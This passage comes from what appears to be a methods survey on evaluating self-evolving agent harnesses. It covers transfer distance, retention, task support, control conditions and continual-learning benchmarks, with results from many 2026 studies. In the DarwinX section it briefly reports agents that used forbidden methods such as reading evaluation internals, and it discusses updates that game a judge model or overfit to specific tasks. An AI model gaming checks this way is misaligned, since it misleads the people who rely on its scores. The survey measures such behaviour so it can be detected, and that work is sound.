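Another common summary is retention, the gain on the test tasks divided by the gain on the learning tasks. *HarnessBank* (Luo, Xue et al., 2026) reports retention for seven benchmarks but warns against using it as a test, because both gains are noisy and a small gain on the learning tasks inflates the ratio.

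HarnessBank is an evolution method that keeps the best harness for each kind of failure and combines them. On Terminal-Bench 2, it gained 6.3 points on the learning tasks and 9.3 on the test tasks, so retention was 148%. On LiveCode, a set of programming problems, it gained 21.0 points on the learning tasks and 13.7 on the test tasks, so retention was 65%. LiveCode has lower retention but a larger test gain. Retention on Terminal-Bench 2 is also much less certain. If the learning gain had been 2 points lower or higher, retention would have been 216% or 112%. The same changes on LiveCode would have given 72% or 60%.

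A method can also score high on retention by learning little. One that gains one point on the learning tasks and one on the test tasks retains 100% of its gain, but HarnessBank's result on LiveCode is still better. The gain on the test tasks, reported with its uncertainty, is a better measure for comparing methods.

Luo and colleagues also moved evolved harnesses between models. Their main agent ran on Qwen3.6-27B, which often used up its whole reasoning budget and returned an empty answer. The harness HarnessBank evolved for it turns reasoning off after such a failure so that the agent can recover. On Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, this harness raised the score by 11.7 points with Qwen3.6-27B and by 11.0 with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model that had the same problem. It lowered the score by 1.5 points with Gemini 3 Flash, which reasons too little. A harness evolved for Gemini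 made the model reason more and raised its score by 15.3 points.

The first harness solved a real problem that Gemini doesn't have, so its failure on Gemini doesn't mean that it relied on a shortcut. Changing the base model is the right test for someone who expects to replace the model and keep the harness. For someone who can rerun the evolution with each new model, it matters more whether the method finds a good harness every time.

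### Tests on other benchmarks and domains

Real benchmarks differ in many ways at once, so a gain across them is harder to interpret. *DarwinX* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports four tests and orders them by distance from the learning tasks. The method keeps a population of harnesses, limits how much a new harness may lose on tasks its parent solved, and tries to merge harnesses that solve different tasks.

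| Learning tasks | Test tasks | Comparison score | Evolved harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | the same 89 tasks | 75.5 | 83.2 | +7.7 |
| 94 TerminalWorld tasks | 41 other TerminalWorld tasks | 61.0 | 68.3 | +7.3 |
| 300 synthetic web tasks | 1,260 tasks from WebArena-Infinity | 43.5 | 93.0 | +49.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified | 80.8 | 84.2 | +3.4 |

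In the first row, DarwinX was scored on the tasks it had learned from, so the distance is zero. In the second row, the score rose from 25 to 28 of 41 tasks, a gain that chance could easily explain (Zhang and colleagues calculate p = 0.45). Meanwhile, the score on the subset of learning tasks used for screening rose from 50.5% to 100%.

The web result is much stronger. During learning, a language model judged the agent's work on synthetic tasks, while the final test used the benchmark's own tasks and programmatic checks. An update that only raised the judge's scores would probably have failed this test. Zhang and colleagues also audited how the agent reached its answers and counted it as a failure if the agent used a forbidden method, such as reading the evaluation's internal data. These violations fell from 293 to 17.

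But the shift is narrower than "synthetic to real" suggests, because the synthetic tasks came from descriptions of the benchmark's applications, so the agent could learn how those applications work. The starting harness, which came from a coding agent, was also poor. It scored 25.0% on the Gmail tasks, whereas Browser Use, an existing web agent, scored 86.1% overall with the same model. For someone who already has a good web agent, the evolved harness's 6.9-point lead over Browser Use is a better guide to its value than its gain over the starting harness.

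The last row doesn't show a gain over the harness DarwinX started from, because the 80.8 belongs to a different harness. This test also changed both the model and the benchmark. The harness had evolved with GPT-5.5 on another benchmark, and was tested on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.8. Its score of 84.2% shows that the harness still works after both changes, but without the starting harness's score we can't tell whether evolution helped.

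#### One harness for several benchmarks

An evolution method can also learn from several benchmarks at once, which should make it harder for an update to depend on one protocol. Xu (2026) tried this in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, starting from a 49-line harness. (This Xu is not the lead author of *SelfImprove-Bench*.) Each round used 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, covering command-line work, bug fixing, questions about documents, customer service and general assistant tasks.

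With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness gained an average of 4.95 points on held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used for learning, and 12.47 points (95% interval 8.63 to 16.32) on five benchmarks absent from learning. The separate results make the larger gain on unfamiliar benchmarks less surprising than the averages suggest.

| Benchmark absent from learning | Starting harness | Evolved harness | Gain |
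|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.00 | 90.00 | +56.00 |
| DeepSWE | 62.26 | 67.92 | +5.66 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.56 | 50.16 | +0.60 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.49 | 68.56 | +0.07 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.00 | 78.00 | 0.00 |

BrowseComp-Plus contributes 11.2 of the 12.47 points. Its document collection is so large that one broad search can print tens of millions of characters, and the starting harness passed all of this to the model. On 65 tasks, the next request exceeded the model's input limit and the run ended. With the evolved harness, which cuts long outputs, the model answered 57 of those 65 correctly.

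Cutting long outputs is a real improvement and clearly transfers. But Codex, OpenAI's production harness, scored 93 on the same benchmark, so Xu's method mostly repaired a fault that good harnesses don't have. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.58 points, with an interval that includes zero. The size of the transferred gain depended mainly on how often the starting harness hit the problem the update fixed.

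SWE-bench Verified also shows that a benchmark can be new to a method but still similar to its learning tasks. One of the five learning benchmarks, SWE-Bench Pro, has the same kind of task as SWE-bench Verified.

Xu then let the harness learn on Claw-Eval for two more rounds, mixing in some old tasks it had already solved. The average on the original five benchmarks fell by 2.69 points. A rule added in one round had made a category of assistant tasks impossible to complete, and the old tasks in that round happened to include none from that category. Replaying old tasks can fail to reveal such damage unless they cover every kind of task the agent must still be able to do.

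#### A domain absent from selection

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used a test further from the learning tasks. Their system, AIDE², rewrites a research agent that improves programs through repeated experiments. It selected versions of the agent on machine-learning problems, algorithm contests and harness design. Srikanth and colleagues then ran two of the selected versions, from steps 47 and 85 of the search, on four outside benchmarks.

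Three of these cover familiar kinds of work. The fourth asks the agent to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, and no selection task involved weather or physics. Both versions found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three runs. The starting agent and a production agent built by engineers each found a comparable solution at most once in three runs.

This is good evidence that the updates made the agent more reliable on an unfamiliar problem. But all three runs used the same task, so they measure only how consistently the agent solves that task. More runs of it would not show how reliably the agent handles other scientific programs.

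The best version also depended on the test. Version 85 did best on the algorithm contests (ALE-Bench) and on a set of research codebases (FML-Bench), while version 47 did best on machine-learning competitions (MLE-Bench) and weather. Testing on only one of these benchmarks could have favoured either version, depending on which benchmark was chosen.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested agents in another domain absent from the learning tasks, writing fast code for graphics processors. They counted how often an agent's code looked faster in an isolated speed test but didn't deliver the improvement inside a real training program. This fell from about 21 of 38 cases (55%) to about 12 (32%). The speed test alone would not have shown this change.

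#### Transferring the ability to improve

All the tests so far measure whether an improved agent solves other tasks. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also test whether the agent has become better at improving agents. (They are not the group behind DarwinX.) Their program contains a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which rewrites both agents.

The measure imp@k holds the meta agent fixed and lets it create up to k new task agents in a new domain. The improvement is the test score of the new agent with the best validation score, minus the starting agent's test score. With k = 50, the original meta agent's median improvement on grading Olympiad mathematics was 0.0 over five runs. Meta agents that had evolved on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots produced large improvements on the same task. In an experiment that separated the effects of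 the meta agent and the task agent, nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent.

The new domain was very different from the old ones, but the starting agent scored zero there because it didn't write its answers in the required format, so part of any improvement comes from learning the format. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for paper review. As with OfficeQA, a starting agent that knows the format would be a fairer baseline.

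In SelfImprove-Bench's main experiments, none of the changes that HyperAgents kept affected the part that writes updates. The method can improve how it writes updates, but it doesn't always do so, and a gain by the task agent on another game isn't evidence that it did.

### A rule for choosing the distance

The organisers should first write down where people will use the winning harness or method. The main test should be only as far from the learning tasks as it must be to cover that use. A company that will keep processing the same kind of invoice needs a test on new invoices of that kind, including some as hard as the hardest it receives. A company that sells a general agent needs a test on other benchmarks, and one that will switch models without repeating the evolution needs a test with another model.

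For a general comparison of methods, a different task that needs the same ability is a good main test. Many shortcuts that work across a benchmark, even on new instances, should fail on a different task with its own format, while a real improvement in planning or searching could still help. Transfer can work in one direction and fail in the other, so the organisers should use several pairs of tasks and test both directions.

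Four precautions make the result easier to interpret:

1. Add new instances of the learning tasks as a nearer test. If a method gains nothing there, a failure farther away says little about transfer.
2. Add one test beyond the intended use to see where the gain ends.
3. Change one thing at a time where possible. If the benchmark and the model both have to change, run the starting harness under the new conditions too.
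4. Let each method learn directly on separate tasks from the distant benchmark. If it still gains nothing, the test may have no room for improvement, or the method may be unable to use it.

A zero gain can also mean that the learning tasks contained nothing useful for the test, and this possibility needs a separate check. These tests all measure an agent after it has stopped learning, so they don't cover changes that happen while it learns.

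The organisers should choose the main distance before they see any results, because with five or six distances to pick from, most methods will look best at one of them.

Researchers should also report each distance separately. DarwinX's headline figure is an average gain of about 17 points, which matches the mean of the four differences in its table. That mean combines a score on the learning tasks, a gain of three tasks, a large gain over a weak web agent and a difference from another harness. Without the web result, it would be about 6 points. Xu's average would fall from 12.47 to 1.58 without BrowseComp-Plus. In both cases, the average depends more on which benchmarks the researchers included than on how well the updates transfer. A table with the starting score, the final score and the number of tasks at each distance lets readers find the result that matches their use.

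## Making sure the learning tasks teach something the test needs

Suppose a method learns from a company's invoice disputes and then does no better on contract reviews. This counts against the method only if the disputes contained something useful for the reviews that the method failed to learn.

A benchmark can settle this in advance by giving every test task verified support. A test task has support if at least one learning task calls for a rule or procedure that the test task also needs, and the support counts as verified once someone has checked it before any method runs. The tasks must still differ, or a method could succeed by memorising answers. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoAgentBench*, searched for such links in existing benchmarks, while Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GDPevo*, planned the links first and generated new tasks around them. (This Gao is not the lead author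 of the survey on self-evolving agents.)

### Links found in existing tasks

Gao and colleagues started with 2,605 tasks from four public benchmarks, which cover web research, programming contests, bug fixing and office work. They built the links in four steps:

1. Three models attempted every task four times each, in two different harnesses.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the successful and failed traces for each task, with the reference answer at hand, and wrote cards describing reusable procedures. Each card has a trigger, the steps, evidence from the traces, and a boundary beyond which the procedure doesn't apply.
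3. A similarity search proposed pairs of cards that might describe the same procedure. Three models judged each pair, and a human expert decided whenever they were not unanimous. Of the 7,326 original cards, this left 170 distinct "abilities" that at least two tasks share.
4. Gao and colleagues linked any two tasks with an ability in common. They then chose 528 learning tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares an ability with at least one learning task.

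One card comes from a contest problem about counting the rotations that turn one long string into another. The agent built a full-length string for every possible rotation, which was too slow for the largest hidden test. The advice on the card is to join the string to itself and run a fast pattern-matching algorithm over the result. Other tasks where agents make the same mistake are linked to this one.

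On average, 8.3 learning tasks support each test task, with the count capped at ten per test task. But some of these links may mean little. In web research, two tasks picked at random from the 572 in the graph share an ability 40% of the time, so a random split would probably also have given nearly every test task support. An ability that common may be little more than a habit of searching carefully. In bug fixing, the graph includes only 113 of the 500 tasks.

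To check that the links are useful, Gao and colleagues wrote skills from the learning tasks' cards and gave the agent the skills that match each test task's ability. They compared this reference condition, called Anchor, with ReasoningBank, GEPA and Memento (which retrieves the most similar past case). The table shows the average gain in points over the four domains and two harnesses, with three runs each. It also shows how many of the 24 combinations of model, harness and domain got worse.

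| Method | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma-4-31B | Combinations that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 |
| Anchor | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 |

Most of the individual scores have standard errors of 3 to 6 points, so the smaller losses may be noise. Memento's largest loss is well beyond that range, with Qwen3.5-27B's bug-fixing score falling from 45.8 to 9.5 in one harness. In the other harness, Memento raised the same model's bug-fixing score by 2.9 points. Without the one large drop, Memento's average gain with this model would be about 2.5 points.

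Anchor gained everywhere, so the learning tasks contain something useful. Gao and colleagues conclude that the automatic methods are weak at extracting lessons or at matching them to new tasks. That is plausible, but Anchor used extra information for both steps. The model that wrote its cards saw the reference answers, while the automatic methods received only pass/fail results for their attempts. The label used to look up a skill came from an analysis of the test task's traces and answer, and a label like "string pattern matching" is itself a hint about how to solve the task. A fairer reference would choose the skill using only the test question.

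### Links designed into new tasks

GDPevo has 24 groups of tasks, each with five learning tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated business. The tasks depend on company rules that a model can't know in advance, such as which sales contacts get priority. Before any task exists, an agent lists the rules and decides which tasks will use each one. Each learning task involves only some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. In the group about sales leads, for example, a test task may require both the priority rule and the rule for excluding blacklisted contacts, although no learning task combines them. An agent that copies a whole solution from a learning task should therefore fail.

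Zhou and colleagues had each agent write what it learned into a skill, and varied how much the agent could see while learning. The table shows test scores in percent, averaged over three runs per task. In the column for scores, the agent had three rounds of attempts and feedback.

| Model | No learning | Tasks only | Tasks and scores | Tasks and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
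| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

Agents that saw only the tasks couldn't check their answers, yet they gained 27% to 50% as much as agents that also saw the answers. They may have guessed some rules from the database, but learning how to query it would also have helped. Zhou and colleagues say that planning the links makes gains attributable to learning. That holds for learning in general, but part of the gain may come from learning something other than the planned rules.

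They also estimated how much the learning tasks could teach. A person without expertise in the field worked with GPT-5.5 on each test task, with full access to the learning tasks' answers, notes and graders. These pairs scored 91.6%, which is good evidence that the learning tasks teach what the test needs. The score is less useful as a target for agents, because the pairs had a human's help and more material than any agent in the table.

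Two of the groups show the value of tracing each rule. In the court-administration group, DeepSeek with its learned skill scored 73.9% on the learning tasks but 39.8% on the test tasks, below its 48.4% without learning. The learning tasks contained useful rules, but the skill kept the rules without their conditions, so the agent could treat a case with no final order as closed.

In the clinical-triage group, GLM-5.2's score fell from 64.3% to 58.9%. The agent can read a protocol during the test that already contains many of the thresholds it needs, so there was little left to learn. One learning case had a potassium level of 3.2 and a follow-up at 08:00. The related test case had a level of 2.8 with heart symptoms, and the protocol required urgent escalation and a follow-up at 18:00. An agent that reuses 08:00 from the learning case gets the follow-up time wrong. Both groups count as failed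 transfer in the average, but the triage result is partly due to a flaw in the benchmark.

Even when the learning tasks teach what the test needs, a benchmark may not tell methods apart. Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of writing the skill, with the correct answers available each time, and found that gains varied more between models than between methods. With GPT-5.5, a one-sentence instruction to summarise the experience gained 15.5 points, and four ready-made skill-writing tools gained 11.1 to 13.0. With DeepSeek, all five gained between 4.3 and 5.5.

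### What each kind of link can hide

The links found between existing tasks depend on which person or model looks for them. One model wrote all the cards for EvoAgentBench, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how another model's cards would differ. They also preferred test tasks on which the starting agents had room to improve. As with Evo-Bench, this can inflate the gains and favour some methods, although they argue that comparisons are unaffected because every method uses the same split.

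An earlier version of the benchmark allows a rough check. EverMind's *EvoAgentBench* page describes its links as based on topic, code repository, problem type or occupation. Some results differed greatly between the versions. With Qwen3.5-397B in one harness, ReasoningBank gained 40 points on bug fixing in the earlier version and lost 5.4 points in the later one. The earlier test had only 26 bug-fixing tasks, which may explain much of the difference.

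Averages over the four domains and two Qwen models that both versions share look more stable. In the earlier version, ReasoningBank gained 4.6 points, GEPA 4.3 and Memento 1.9. In the later one, the changes were 3.0, 2.4 and −0.5. The order is the same, although the gap between ReasoningBank and GEPA is too small in either version to rank them confidently. A ranking is easier to trust when it stays the same after the organisers change how they define the links.

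Designed links can also produce misleading gains. The GDPevo pipeline kept a group only if learning from the correct answers raised the test score by roughly 10 to 30 points and left it below 80%. This check used GPT-5.5, which gains an average of 15.1 points from answers on the finished benchmark. That gain largely results from the selection, so it isn't independent evidence that self-improvement works. The selection may also have favoured learning from answers over learning from scores, because the check used only answers.

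Agents running the same model also wrote the tasks, answers and graders. Zhou and colleagues kept these agents separate and had six other agents review each group, but patterns typical of the model could still appear in both the learning and test tasks. A benchmark with designed links therefore needs the same search for shortcuts as any other.

An agent can also satisfy a designed rule without learning it, by writing down each correction as an exception. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test to detect this. The hidden rules define which values belong together. A task gives one example, and feedback during practice reveals one more value that belongs and one that doesn't. The test then uses values the agent has never seen, including some that look similar but don't belong, so a list of past corrections can't cover them. Qiu and colleagues also checked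 that other models rarely guess the groupings, so an agent is unlikely to pass the test using prior knowledge alone.

### Separating experience from extra text

After learning, an agent usually starts the test with extra text in its prompt. The text might help because it contains the right lesson, or because it makes the model more careful, which almost any notes could do. To tell these apart, an evaluator can run the same starting agent on the same test tasks under four conditions.

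| Condition | What the agent receives | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| No prior experience | nothing | the baseline |
| Related | experience from tasks that support the test | against no experience: the total effect |
| Unrelated | the same amount of experience from other tasks | against related: whether relevance matters |
| Shuffled | related experience in the wrong order, or matched to the wrong tasks | against related: whether order or matching matters |

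The meaning of "shuffled" varies between papers. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it means notes from an unrelated series of research tasks, which would be "unrelated" in the table. For two models, these notes improved the final results over no memory about as much as the relevant notes did. With no memory as the only baseline, the whole gain would have appeared to come from relevant experience.

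Relevance mattered much more in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), which studied agents trained to keep notes in files. Erasing an agent's notes partway through a task lowered its success rate by 14.1 points on average. Replacing them with notes of the same length from another task lowered it by 11.5 points, so most of the notes' benefit came from their content.

The replacement text should match the real experience in length and style. *VibeMemBench* (2026) replaced experience from coding tasks with a few sentences about dumplings, sunny weather and a cat. All three models' scores fell by 0.7 to 3.4 points, which is within the range of chance. This rules out a benefit from adding just any text, but notes from a different coding task would have been a stricter control.

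GDPevo also includes a small test of unrelated experience. Zhou and colleagues took one task group each from sales, procurement and investment, and tested the skill learned from each group on the other two. Skills learned from correct answers lowered the score in five of the six tests, so their gains depended on the domain. Skills learned from scores raised it in three of the six. Among these, the procurement skill added 6.5 points on investment tasks, about the same as the 6.6 points it added on its own test tasks. Some of what the agent learned from scores was apparently general, although three groups are too few to be sure.

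### What five seeds can show

In *MC-EvoBench*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all four conditions in Minecraft with an agent that keeps a written memory of its past attempts. After the learning phase, they froze the memory and reset the world and inventory so that no tools or materials could carry over.

In the wooden-tool experiment, the related tasks end with making an axe and the test ends with making a shovel. Both require the agent to collect a log and make planks, sticks and a crafting table first. The score is the share of the five stages the agent completes. Song and colleagues repeated the test with five random seeds, and the table shows their scores as the number of stages completed. Their shuffled condition uses the related tasks in reverse order.

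| Seed | No prior experience | Related | Unrelated | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total, out of 25 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Average score | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.240 |

Related experience did worse than none and slightly worse than shuffled experience. To see how much this means, take the difference between related and no experience for each seed: 0, −0.2, −0.4, +0.2 and −0.2. The mean is −0.12 and the standard deviation is 0.228, so the 95% interval is

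−0.12 ± 2.776 × 0.228/√5 = −0.12 ± 0.28,

or −0.40 to +0.16. The true effect could be a loss of two stages out of five or a gain of almost one. The difference between related and shuffled experience is −0.04, a single stage out of 25, with an interval from −0.31 to +0.23.

The third seed accounts for much of the apparent harm. Without it, the agent completed four of 20 stages with no experience and three with related experience. Five seeds are also too few for a count of ups and downs to be convincing. Even if all five had gone down, chance alone would produce five changes in the same direction 1 time in 16, or about 6% of the time.

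The experiment found no benefit from related experience, but it doesn't show that such experience does harm. The stone-tool experiment supports the same conclusion. Its scores were 0.150, 0.050, 0.025 and 0.075 in the same order. No seed improved with related experience, but the interval for the difference from no experience, −0.23 to +0.03, includes zero. Song and colleagues say that another agent or a larger learning budget might show a gain.

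In their records, the agent's average stage-completion score was only 0.080 while it was learning on the related wooden-tool tasks, which may explain the missing benefit. The axe and the shovel share four stages, so the tasks should support each other, but a memory made mostly of failures may contain very little about how to complete those stages. Support therefore has to be checked in the rollouts the method learns from as well as in the tasks. The same problem could affect the web-research part of EvoAgentBench, where Qwen3.5-27B solves only about one test task in ten before learning.

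The shuffled condition also tested something other than order. In reverse order, the tasks begin with making an axe from an empty inventory, and a run stops at the first stage the agent fails. Song and colleagues recorded 25 timeouts and no completed stages, which is the result you would get if five agents each spent their 2,250 steps on five failed attempts of 450 steps. The agents apparently never reached the other stages. Collecting the experience in the normal order and then shuffling the finished notes would have been better.

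### Whether guaranteed support makes the test too easy

In deployment, nobody guarantees that a new task resembles an old one. A gain measured only on supported tasks will therefore usually be too high as a forecast. If a share p of the new tasks has support, the overall gain is

G = p·g_s + (1 − p)·g_u,

where g_s is the gain on supported tasks and g_u the gain on the rest. The second gain can be negative, because irrelevant lessons can mislead an agent. Suppose a method gains 15 points on supported tasks and loses 2 on the others. If 30% of new tasks have support, the overall gain is 3.1 points, and if fewer than about 12% do, the method makes the agent worse.

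A method also needs to recognise when not to use its memory. EverMind warns that a wrong skill can make an agent fail a task it would otherwise have solved, and that most methods apply skills too readily. If every test task is guaranteed a relevant lesson in memory, the benchmark does little to penalise a method that always applies one. Organisers can correct for this by adding test tasks with no relevant lesson and reporting the gain on them separately.

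Lessons can also become outdated after the organisers have checked them. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents with valid experience succeeded in 97 to 100% of runs. Agents with out-of-date experience succeeded in 46% of runs after one earlier task and 26% after ten.

EvoAgentBench may also favour methods that represent abilities the way it does. It defines abilities as written procedures with triggers, which is close to how a skill library stores its lessons. By contrast, a harness change that cuts long tool outputs, like the one that helped so much on BrowseComp-Plus, would improve many tasks whether or not they share an ability.

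The results so far don't show a clear bias. GEPA writes one prompt for all tasks and doesn't look anything up, yet its average gain over the three models is 3.5 points, compared with 2.1 for ReasoningBank and −0.5 for Memento. But all three methods store text, and the GDPevo experiments used only skills, so neither benchmark's results show whether the bias affects methods that rewrite harness code. The unsupported tasks are even more important in a comparison that includes such methods, because a large gain on those tasks would reveal an improvement that the ability labels missed.

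## Testing agents while tasks, rules or tools change

The tests described so far measure an agent once, after it has stopped learning. That is enough for someone who will freeze the harness and use it under stable conditions. But many deployed agents keep learning while users bring new kinds of tasks, companies change their rules, and developers update websites and tools. What an agent learns later can then undo what it learned earlier, and a single final score may not show this.

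In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) let three evolution methods learn from two blocks of 50 tasks from BFCL, a benchmark in which the agent fulfils requests by calling software tools. In the first block, users leave out a necessary detail and the agent has to ask for it. In the second, users give every detail and the benchmark penalises unnecessary questions. The tools stay the same, and nobody tells the agent that the block has changed.

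Chen and colleagues saved a copy of the harness, or checkpoint, at the start and after each block. They tested each checkpoint on 50 held-out tasks of each kind, with eight rollouts per task. The table gives the scores in percent, calculated from the starting scores and gains they report.

| Method | Held-out requests | Start | After block 1 | After block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | detail missing | 53.8 | 69.3 | 56.3 |
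| GEPA | all details given | 77.3 | 78.5 | 83.8 |
| ReasoningBank | detail missing | 53.8 | 66.3 | 58.3 |
| ReasoningBank | all details given | 77.3 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Meta-Harness | detail missing | 53.8 | 63.3 | 65.3 |
| Meta-Harness | all details given | 77.3 | 76.3 | 75.3 |

The three methods ended with similar average gains of 4.5, 4.5 and 4.8 points, but GEPA had lost 13 of the 15.5 points it once gained on requests with a missing detail. Meta-Harness kept its whole gain on those requests and got slightly worse on the others.

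### Forward transfer, retention and rule adaptation

Scores by checkpoint make it possible to measure three things separately:

- Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the agent has not yet learned from. In the BFCL stream, it is the change on complete requests during block 1: about +1.2 points for GEPA, −1.5 for ReasoningBank and −1.0 for Meta-Harness.
- Retention is how well an earlier skill survives later learning. Here it is the change on requests with a missing detail during block 2: −13.0, −8.0 and +2.0 points.
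- Rule adaptation is the improvement on tasks that follow a changed rule, once the agent has seen examples of the change.

For rule adaptation, suppose a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14. These scores are invented:

| Test requests | Before any example | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds under the 14-day rule | 20 | 55 | 80 |
| Refunds under the 30-day rule | 90 | 60 | 30 |
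| Requests unrelated to refunds | 70 | 70 | 69 |

The agent has gained 60 points under the new rule and lost 60 under the old one. The loss isn't a failure of retention, because the shop no longer wants the old behaviour. In the BFCL stream, both kinds of request remain valid and a good agent would learn when to ask, so GEPA's loss does count as a failure of retention. The test designer has to decide which old tasks are still valid after each change.

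### When new tasks arrive on Terminal-Bench

In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026) tested whether a method can improve the same agent twice. In phase 1, each method had 200 rollouts to improve a GPT-5.5 agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers then added 10 new hard tasks and tested the agent on all 22 before it could learn from the new ones. In phase 2, each method had another 200 rollouts on all 22 tasks. The agent had two attempts per task in every test.

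Besides GEPA and Meta-Harness, the study included RELAI-VCL, which could change any part of the harness but rejected edits that broke tasks the agent could already solve. The table gives the share of attempts that passed. The column for the new tasks alone can be calculated from the two columns before it.

| Agent | First 12 tasks, after phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after phase 1 | 10 new tasks alone, after phase 1 | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 |
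|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 62.5 | 56.8 | 50 | 56.8 |
| GEPA | 70.8 | 54.5 | 35 | 72.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 66.7 | 68.2 | 70 | 59.1 |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2 | 72.7 | 65 | 77.3 |

When the new tasks arrived, GEPA's score fell from 70.8 to 54.5. The starting agent's score also fell, from 62.5 to 56.8, so part of GEPA's drop reflects harder tasks. On the new tasks alone, GEPA's agent passed 7 of 20 attempts and the starting agent passed 10. A difference of three attempts is too small to show that GEPA did harm. GEPA's prompt is better evidence of overfitting, because it had grown from 5 lines to 103 and consisted largely of lessons named after particular tasks.

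Wang and colleagues conclude that only RELAI-VCL both transferred to new tasks and kept improving, and they connect this with its rejection of harmful edits. But Meta-Harness did slightly better on the new tasks, with 14 passes to RELAI-VCL's 13. RELAI-VCL's lead on all 22 tasks came from the 12 it had learned on. The methods also differed in what they could edit, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of rejecting harmful edits. All three researchers work at RELAI.ai, the company behind RELAI-VCL.

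The final scores combine old and new tasks, so we can't tell from them how well each agent retained its skill on the first 12. By phase 2 every task had become a learning task, so GEPA's recovery to 72.7 may have come from more task-specific lessons. Testing on a third group of tasks, kept out of both phases, would have helped to check this.

### Following one skill through later updates

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, built EvoPathBench to measure generalisation, retention and rule adaptation in separate experiments. The agent trades in simulated markets based on records from a cryptocurrency exchange. There are six families of task, such as markets with a lasting trend or sudden jumps. The benchmark has 1,800 streams, each with five learning episodes, and saves a checkpoint before the first episode and after every episode. The streams follow three designs:

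- An accumulation stream has five episodes from one family. The test uses new episodes from that family, some similar to the learning episodes and some with different opponents or a different presentation of the market.
- An interference stream has two episodes from one family and then three from other families. The test compares scores on the same held-out episode after the second and fifth learning episodes.
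- A reversal stream has three episodes in which one relation holds and two in which it has changed. The test uses an episode with the changed relation, before the agent has seen the change and again after one and two examples.

Lin and colleagues also ran the same streams with an agent that never updates, and subtracted its results from those of the updating agents. The table shows some of the differences, in the benchmark's score units. Higher is better except for retention loss.

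| Method | Similar episodes | Changed conditions | Retention loss | Rule change, one example | Rule change, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillBoost | +1.60 | +0.54 | −0.21 | +0.67 | +0.28 |
| Trace2Skill | +0.82 | +0.29 | −0.48 | −0.64 | +0.23 |
| SkillOpt | +0.76 | −0.27 | +0.53 | −0.58 | +0.41 |
| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.46 | −0.17 | −0.31 | +0.47 | +0.72 |

SkillOpt improved on similar episodes but did worse than the unchanging agent when conditions changed, and it lost more of its earlier skill. SkillBoost has the best generalisation scores, though Lin's own group developed it. No result for rule adaptation is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the last two columns can't be used to rank the methods.

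The unchanging agent is especially important for measuring retention because it shows how much scores fall by chance. Its score fell in 23.6% of cases, although it had nothing to forget. SkillOpt's score fell less often, in 20.8% of cases, but its falls were larger. In the worst tenth of cases, SkillOpt lost 12.7 points on average and the unchanging agent lost 7.5. Counting only how often scores fell would therefore make SkillOpt look safer than an agent that never changes.

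The forgetting measure used by Chen and colleagues also counts drops in score and ignores gains. Each score comes from 400 rollouts, so chance alone could make an unchanged agent appear to forget up to about 1.4 points on average. GEPA's 13-point loss is far larger than that, but some of the smaller losses in their study are not.

As another useful control, EvoPathBench tests the agent with its memory or skill switched off. SkillBoost's score fell by 1.24 without its skill. SkillOpt's score hardly changed, which is a reason to doubt that its skill caused its gain.

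Lin and colleagues also tested the idea behind RELAI-VCL more directly by running one updater with and without checks that reject unhelpful or harmful edits. With the checks, the gain under changed conditions rose by 1.42 and the retention loss fell by 0.30. Harmful updates fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the updater now missed a better candidate 16.5% of the time. The checks helped mostly because the updater accepted fewer edits, and they did not predict held-out performance any better.

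### Repairing a failure without learning a general lesson

An agent can also appear to learn because it fixes each mistake when it retries. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured these repairs separately from improvement on new tasks.

Zhao and colleagues built a stream of tasks for each model from those it had failed three times in a row. Only failed attempts led to updates, and neither the agent nor the updater received the grader's verdict. After an update, the agent retried the failed task. They also froze successive checkpoints and tested them on a fixed set of unseen tasks, such as 134 household tasks in ALFWorld.

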